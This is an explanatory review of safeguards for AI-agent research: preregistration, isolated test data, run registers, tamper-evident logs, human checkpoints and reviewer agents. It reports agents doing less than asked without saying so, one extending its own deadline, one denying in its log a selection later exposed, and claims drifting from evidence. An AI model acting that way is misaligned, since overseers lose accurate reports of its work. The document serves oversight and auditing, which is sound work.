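An analysis plan fixes the outcome, the sample, the statistical model and the rule for reaching a conclusion before anyone sees a result. When an agent will do the work, the plan has to describe the agent too. The template in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* requires the full text of every prompt, the model's settings and, for models on a provider's servers, the version and the date of access.

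*LoopTitan* (Tian, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a project on language-model design in which agents wrote code and ran experiments under written plans. Each plan specified the models to compare, the only differences allowed between them, the criteria for an answer and a budget of computing time. In one study, the researchers registered five predictions about a setting that shrinks the contribution of some layers. Three held, one held in part and one failed, and the public record includes all five.

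A plan prevents the researchers from changing the test afterwards, but the test itself may still be weak. One of the successful predictions was that the setting would lower a model's error by more than 2 points on the study's scale. The error fell by 4.0 points in the planned test, which used a single random seed, but the average fall over three seeds was 1.4 points, which is within the noise.

Plans are also hard to enforce when the data already exist. Echenique and He (2021), in *Screening p-Hackers*, point out that a researcher can open a public dataset before preregistering. Agents make this easier to hide. A researcher can let one agent search the data, write up the winning specification as a plan, and give the plan to a fresh agent, whose log will show that it followed the plan exactly. If the data are restricted, the data centre can rule this out by confirming when the project first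 opened the files.

Researchers may change a preregistered plan even in good faith, but readers can then see the change. Fujimura (2026), in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, preregistered five runs of an agent that chose its own research questions. After seeing three results, Fujimura counted an earlier pilot as one of the five and cancelled the last run. The paper reports this as a deviation.

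Criticising a plan is also cheap. In Fujimura's runs, a second model criticised the agent's top five research questions for about $2 per run. The criticism never changed the agent's choice of question, but it changed the measurements every time. In one study of crop diversity, the agent had planned to calibrate and validate its estimates with the same satellite-based map, so both steps would have shared the map's errors. After the criticism, it switched to farmers' declarations.

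### Test data the agent cannot reach

Keeping test data away from an agent is a stronger safeguard than telling it not to look. In *Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?* (2026), each agent started in a new folder that contained only the task, a table of observations and empty working space. The correct answers, grading code and earlier results were stored elsewhere. However, the agent's commands ran on a shared machine, so an agent that searched outside its folder might still have found them. The benchmark therefore keeps the raw record of the agent's tool use so that auditors can check for such access.

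Test scores need the same protection as the data. If an agent can submit 20 models and see every score, it can report the best of the 20 without opening the test file. A separate program should score one final submission, or at least record how many the agent made. Locking the data also doesn't undo leakage that happened beforehand, such as the normalisation error in the cancer microbiome study.

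### Preregistering for the next language model

Researchers who use a language model to label texts can rerun it on the same texts until they like the answer. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, June 2026) proposes a safeguard that uses a model not yet released. Researchers settle the prompt and settings on current models, then preregister them with the analysis and a list of eligible model families. Only the analysis run on the first eligible model released afterwards counts, because the researchers could not have tuned their prompt to that model.

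They tested this on two tasks with known answers, using 20 models and 11 configurations of prompts and settings. In the first task, the models judged whether 100 peer reviews from 2020 were AI-generated. The reviews predate public chatbots, so any configuration that labelled at least 3% as AI-generated counted as a successful hack. In the second, the models judged which of two consecutive days in people's food diaries was lower in calories. The second day was lower about half the time, and any configuration that chose it in at least 53% of cases counted as a hack.

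Most hacks did not carry over to the next model. In the review task, 17 of 23 failed (74%), and in the diary task 32 of 44 failed (73%). Thomas and colleagues also preregistered their own experiment, in which six of seven hacks failed on Grok 4.20, the first eligible model to appear.

These rates should be compared with a baseline, because most configurations do not hack most models. In the diary task, 24% of all valid results counted as hacks, and 27% of the configurations that had worked on the previous model worked again. Searching on the old model had therefore given the researcher almost no advantage on the new one, which is the purpose of the protocol. In the review task, 12% of all results were hacks, but 26% of the previously successful configurations worked again, so part of the advantage remained.

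The diary threshold of 53% is also very low. A model guessing at random would reach it on about 31% of sets of 100 pairs. Thomas and colleagues note that conventional significance requires 59%, and only two of the 184 valid results reached that. The diary test therefore provides little evidence about whether strong hacks carry over.

Under this protocol, a researcher who preregistered on a random day would have waited a median of only ten days for the next eligible model, and real effects were about as easy to detect as when the same model repeated the measurement. A dishonest researcher could privately preregister many configurations and report the one that worked. Registries make this harder by blocking near-duplicates or by publishing every plan after a delay. The protocol applies only where a language model produces the data, so it can't help with a regression on an existing survey.

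### Noise as bait

Echenique and He suggest a safeguard for organisations that publish data but can't control how people search it. The organisation adds random errors to the public copy and keeps the original private. Researchers search the public copy, and a finding counts only if it also holds in the original.

In their model, the outcome and every possible cause are yes-or-no variables recorded for N people, and the owner flips each recorded cause with probability q. An uninformed searcher looks through an unlimited number of possible causes and picks one that matches the outcome for everybody. If that cause is really unrelated to the outcome, each match is genuine with probability 1 − q. The finding therefore holds in the original data with probability

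(1 − q)^N.

Without noise, the searcher always succeeds. With 50 people and 5% noise, the probability of success falls to 0.95^50, or about 8%, because false matches mislead the searcher.

An informed researcher considers only two causes, one that always matches the outcome and one that never does. A 5% error rate hardly affects that comparison, so noise hurts people roughly in proportion to how much they search.

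This is a theoretical result for an easy case, since real causes rarely match an outcome perfectly and noise could hide a weak effect. The model also covers a search over causes, while the minimum-wage experiment mainly involved a search over ways to measure employment. AI agents don't clearly belong to either group, because they know the literature and can also try thousands of specifications. The owner would have to limit how often anyone can check a finding against the original, or an agent could test one bait after another.

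The method works even for time series and social networks, where the observations depend on each other and there may be no sensible way to set some of them aside. Statistical agencies such as the US Census Bureau already add noise to protect privacy.

### A register of every run

Scientists kept machine-readable records of automated research long before language models. Ding and colleagues cite the Robot Scientist, a laboratory system that studied yeast genes two decades ago and logged its hypotheses and where they came from. A register for today's agents has to record each run before its result is known, because an agent or its user may otherwise leave out the failures.

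Wong (2026), in *Evaluating Governed LLM-Driven ML Experimentation*, built one for agents that try to improve machine-learning programs. A separate control program, which the agent can't overrule, handles each run:

1. The agent proposes one change.
2. The control program checks that the change affects only files the agent may edit.
3. It writes a marker file to show that a run is open, and then starts the run.
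4. It reads the score and keeps or discards the change under a fixed rule.
5. It adds one permanent record to the register and deletes the marker.

If the run crashes, the marker stays behind, and no new run can start until the register contains a record of the failure.

Wong's register covers 1,445 runs on six tasks. The control program kept the change in 236 of them (16%). Another 662 ran properly without improving the score, and 547 failed. A paper that reported only the kept changes would leave out 84% of the runs.

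Wong also ran 50 trials with a system that logged only valid runs, and 43 of the trials left no record. This loss rate is not typical, because the missing trials are the ones that failed, and every trial in one of the two campaigns failed.

The register also stores checksums of the files at the start of each run, and these exposed a false result. Wong expected agents to repeat fewer bad ideas if they could see summaries of earlier attempts, and fewer still if they could see the reasons for each failure. Only one of three repetitions of the experiment matched this prediction, and the checksums showed that the runs in that repetition had started with files left over from earlier runs, so it was not a fair test.

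Tian and colleagues followed similar rules. Their system created a record of each run before assigning processors to the run, and agents could repeat a run only if the equipment had failed, never because a result looked wrong. The published record has 482 runs, including 31 that failed or were stopped.

A register is complete only if every analysis the agent runs has to go through it. Nearly all the agents in the minimum-wage experiment typed analyses straight into the terminal, so a register that covered only saved scripts would have missed them. Letting the agent keep its own records is also risky. In three of Fujimura's runs, the agent mistook an old message for a new one and extended its deadline by up to 260 seconds. Fujimura had separate records and used those instead.

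A register can also supply the number of tests for a multiple-comparisons correction. *OmniScientist* (2026) describes a system that counts every test an agent attempts, including failed ones, so the agent can't shrink the count afterwards. This is better than letting the agent choose the count, but as the replay experiments showed, a list of the tests an agent ran omits those it would have run on different data.

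### Tamper-evident logs

Someone with access to an ordinary log can edit it without leaving a trace. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) presents a system that makes such edits detectable. The system records the agent's calls to models and tools as they happen, calculates checksums of the record, signs it and gets a timestamp from an outside authority. It then adds the record to a Merkle tree, which repeatedly combines checksums in pairs until only one is left. Any change to an old record changes that final checksum, so anyone who kept a copy of the earlier one can detect the edit.

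In tests, NovaFabric detected all three kinds of tampering that Seyedkazemi Ardebili tried and recorded every expected call to a model or tool. It also removed all 14 types of planted passwords and keys, which would help authors share logs safely, and left nine harmless decoys alone. It captured only about 65% of the kinds of evidence the ten test scenarios required, because it does not yet record some types of event. Replaying a run from stored model responses worked for only two of ten tasks that used tools.

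The main weakness is that whoever holds the signing key can sign a false record, and no later check will detect it. A log signed by its own author mostly protects against tampering by other people, so it would be better for a data centre or computing provider to hold the key. Sealing each log separately doesn't stop an author from sealing 20 and submitting one. Seyedkazemi Ardebili also mentions a different design, in which the services that receive an agent's requests sign receipts for them. With receipts from the database, a reviewer could count an agent's queries without relying on the author.

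### Human checkpoints and changes of scope

Lee and colleagues found that agents sometimes do less than the task requires without asking. Tian and colleagues let only researchers approve new work and changes to a plan, accept changes to the code, authorise spending over budget, and declare a study finished. An agent that could not follow the plan had to stop and present its evidence, up to three options, and a recommendation.

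To support the rules, a software guard rejected code changes outside the files assigned to a task. A checker compared each run's recorded settings with the plan, without relying on the agent's description of what it had done. But the checker only reported deviations, and the agents had to stop the affected runs. The researchers could also delegate decisions, including some approvals of code. Tian and colleagues did not run the same project without these checkpoints, so it is unknown how much the checkpoints helped.

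File restrictions also don't catch permitted edits that change what an analysis means. An agent allowed to edit the analysis script can drop half the patients without touching a forbidden file, so somebody has to compare the script with the plan. Human approval may not catch this either. Lotz and Wenzel cite evidence that people tend to confirm an automated system's decisions instead of questioning them. Reviewers are therefore likely to pay more attention to a few decisions with the evidence attached than to a constant stream of requests.

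### Links from claims to evidence

A reviewer has to find the evidence for each claim in a finished paper. Rasheed and colleagues argue that action logs are poorly suited to this, because they record which papers an agent retrieved and which code it ran but not which of these supports a given sentence. They propose judging agents on four measures: how many claims have links to evidence, whether the evidence supports them, whether the report discloses contradictions, and how much effort an audit takes.

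In *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) describe XCIENTIST, a system they built. Throughout a project, it stores the source passage behind each idea, the code that implements the idea and the experiment behind each conclusion. They call it claim drift when a claim no longer matches its evidence. In one example from another system, an agent proposed an addition to an existing model but built a replacement for it, so the test score, though real, was for a different idea than the one proposed.

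One audit covered claims by XCIENTIST and three other systems on three tasks. It used three types of check: whether a source supported an idea, whether the code matched the idea, and whether the experiments supported the conclusion. XCIENTIST's combined rate of mismatched and unverifiable claims was between 3.6% and 16.7%, depending on the task and type of check. The other systems' rates ranged from 10% to 100%.

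| | Checks | Confirmed mismatches | Could not verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| XCIENTIST | 362 | 3 (1%) | 26 (7%) |
| Three other systems | 344 | 14 (4%) | 172 (50%) |

Most of the advantage comes from the last column. XCIENTIST saves the records needed for the audit, and its developers designed both the system and the audit. The comparison is good evidence that links make claims easier to check, but much weaker evidence that they make claims more accurate. Even so, it is useful for a reviewer to know that they can't verify half the claims in a paper.

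Links to published literature need checking too. According to Lotz and Wenzel, between a quarter and a half of the citations from current models with web search name a real, relevant source that does not support the specific claim it is cited for.

### A reviewer agent that reruns the work

In Fujimura's system, GPT-6.1-Sol did the research and a second agent from a different company, Claude Opus 5.5, reviewed each draft. The research agent had to supply a single command that regenerated all the reported numbers, tables and figures without calling any AI model. The reviewer ran this command on a copy, checked that the plans were older than the results, and compared the claims with the evidence.

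The results in all five drafts reproduced, but the reviewer still raised 40 issues, one of them critical. The leading issues concerned interpretation. In a study of wetland maps, the abstract opened with the largest of four estimates and left out planned conditions that gave different results. In another wetland study, the agent tested whether satellite data improved the matching of similar sites. Its planned control runs with scrambled data changed the results about as much as the real data did. The abstract still presented the improvement, which broke a rule the agent had written in advance. After the review, the paper said that the satellite data had no established benefit.

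Both drafts would have passed if the reviewer had only rerun the pipeline. The reviewer needed the plan to find the missing conditions and the broken rule, so plans, registers and reviewer agents work best together.

The evidence is limited to five papers by one model, with no comparison group. The agent accepted all 40 criticisms at least in part, but the reviewer did not check the revised papers. Two other AI models reviewed the final versions and rated their correctness higher than their novelty or clarity, but they saw only the papers, not the code, data or records. The original reviewer had rerun the agent's code instead of writing its own, so it could have missed an error in that code.

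### Random deep audits

A journal that can't examine every log can pick a few papers at random and examine everything behind them. Suppose it audits 5% of its papers, and each audit has an 80% chance of finding a serious fault if there is one. It will catch only 4% of flawed papers, but an author who publishes ten of them has a 34% chance of having at least one caught.

Random audits would also provide an error rate, which case reports can't. If 200 audits find serious faults in 40 papers, the detected rate is 20%, give or take about 5.5 percentage points. Allowing for the faults that audits miss raises the estimate to 25%. The journal would have to choose the papers after submission, so it would need to require every author to keep full records. It is unclear whether the threat of an audit would change authors' behaviour.

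### What journals, conferences and funders require

The best-known rules for AI-assisted research concern disclosure and responsibility. Since 2023 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose recommendations many medical journals follow, has advised journals to require authors to disclose whether and how they used AI, and not to accept AI systems as authors. For its 2026 conference, ICLR required authors to disclose their use of language models and held them responsible for the content. In 2025 the US National Institutes of Health said it would not treat applications substantially developed by AI as the applicants' original ideas, and limited each researcher to six applications a year. Lotz and Wenzel, who cite the German Research Foundation's guidelines, report that institutions commonly ask for transparency, data protection and critical review of AI results.

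None of these rules requires a run register or a trace log. An author can comply by stating that an agent did the analysis, which gives the reviewer no further evidence to check. Such statements also depend on honest reporting. Ding and colleagues propose a more demanding checklist that pairs each disclosure with the failure it helps to detect and the minimum evidence a reviewer should accept.

### Objections to relying on records

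Agents' logs are usually too long for a person to read, as Lotz and Wenzel point out, but reviewers can check specific details without reading the whole log. If the log has a consistent format, a short program can count how many times the agent estimated the main effect, find when the published specification first appeared, and list which planned runs are missing. Language models can search for less predictable problems, although someone has to check what they flag, given the false alarms in Luo and colleagues' experiment.

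Logs also show what an agent did but not necessarily why, and any explanations the agent gives in them may be wrong. Lotz and Wenzel cite research in which language models followed social biases without mentioning them in their written reasoning, and the immigration agent denied in its log a selection that replays later revealed. An auditor should therefore treat explanations as leads to follow up. Often the agent's reason doesn't matter, as when a paper leads with a different outcome from the one in the plan and the authors have to justify the change regardless.

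A more serious objection is that checking can use up the time the agent saved. For Lotz and Wenzel, checking is already the bottleneck, and agents save the most time where software can test the result against a fixed criterion. They suggest validating standard tools once, as laboratories validate an instrument, so that people only have to check how the agent combined them. In Fujimura's series, the automated review took an average of 39 minutes, while the agent spent nearly ten hours on each draft. The review produced about eight criticisms per paper, few enough for a person to read. Replaying an agent thousands of times is far more expensive and makes sense only for important results.

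### A hypothetical case with restricted health data

In this invented example, a research team asks an AI agent whether a home-monitoring programme reduces hospital readmissions within 30 days. The patient records cannot leave a secure data centre, so the agent runs there on a locally hosted model. The paper covers 12,000 patients, half of them in the programme. It reports that 12.6% of patients in the programme were readmitted, compared with 14.0% of the others (p = 0.024). The reviewer will see only the manuscript.

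The reviewer first checks the arithmetic and finds that the p-value is consistent with the printed rates. With a Bonferroni correction, the p-value would be 0.048 for two tests and 0.072 for three, so the result would not be significant if the agent had run three tests. The most important missing fact is therefore how many analyses the agent ran.

| Possible request | What a satisfactory answer would rule out | What would remain possible |
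|---|---|---|
| The prompt and the plan, with the centre's record of when the team first opened the data | That the team wrote the plan after seeing results | Departures from the plan |
| The centre's register of all runs, with times, code and outputs | Unreported analyses on the centre's machines | Analyses of similar data elsewhere |
| The final code | A mismatch between the stated method and the script | Faults in the patient records |
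| Signed checksums of the code and outputs | Changes to the files after the run | A sound record of a poor analysis |
| Patient totals by hospital and year | Missing hospitals and large merging errors | Errors that leave the totals unchanged |
| A rerun by the centre's staff | Numbers that the code does not produce | Selective reporting |
| Replays of the agent inside the centre | A strong dependence of the agent's choice on the result | Selection by the researchers themselves |

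The reviewer asks for the first four items. They should already exist if the centre keeps a register, and the staff can clear them for release because they don't need to contain individual records. A complete trace log would be riskier to release, since the agent may have printed patients' details while inspecting the data.

The plan was written two weeks before the team first accessed the data, and it includes all adult patients. The register lists 34 runs. Run 2 is the planned analysis, with 13,200 patients and readmission rates of 13.4% and 14.2% (p = 0.18). The published analysis leaves out patients over 85, an exclusion that first appears in run 19. The paper mentions the exclusion but not that it came after a non-significant result.

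The exclusion could still be right. The agent explains in its log that the monitoring devices do not suit very old patients, but it wrote this after run 2. A programme document that set an age limit before the study would be much better evidence, so the reviewer asks whether one exists.

If the 1,200 excluded patients were also split equally between the groups, the two sets of figures imply that about 21% of those in the programme returned to hospital, compared with 16% of those outside it. Nobody planned this comparison, so it is weak evidence of harm, but doctors would want to know about it.

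The reviewer also finds that the script counts patients who died within 30 days as not readmitted, so a programme with more deaths could appear to prevent readmissions. The reviewer asks for the number of deaths in each group, which the centre can release as two totals.

In the report to the editor, the reviewer recommends that the paper lead with the planned analysis, present the age exclusion as exploratory, and give the results for older patients. A rerun can wait, because it would probably return the same 12.6% and 14.0%.

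Without the centre's register, the reviewer could still have noticed that the plan did not mention an age limit, but would not have known about run 2 or its p-value of 0.18. The reviewer could only have asked the authors to run the planned analysis and trusted them to report the result.
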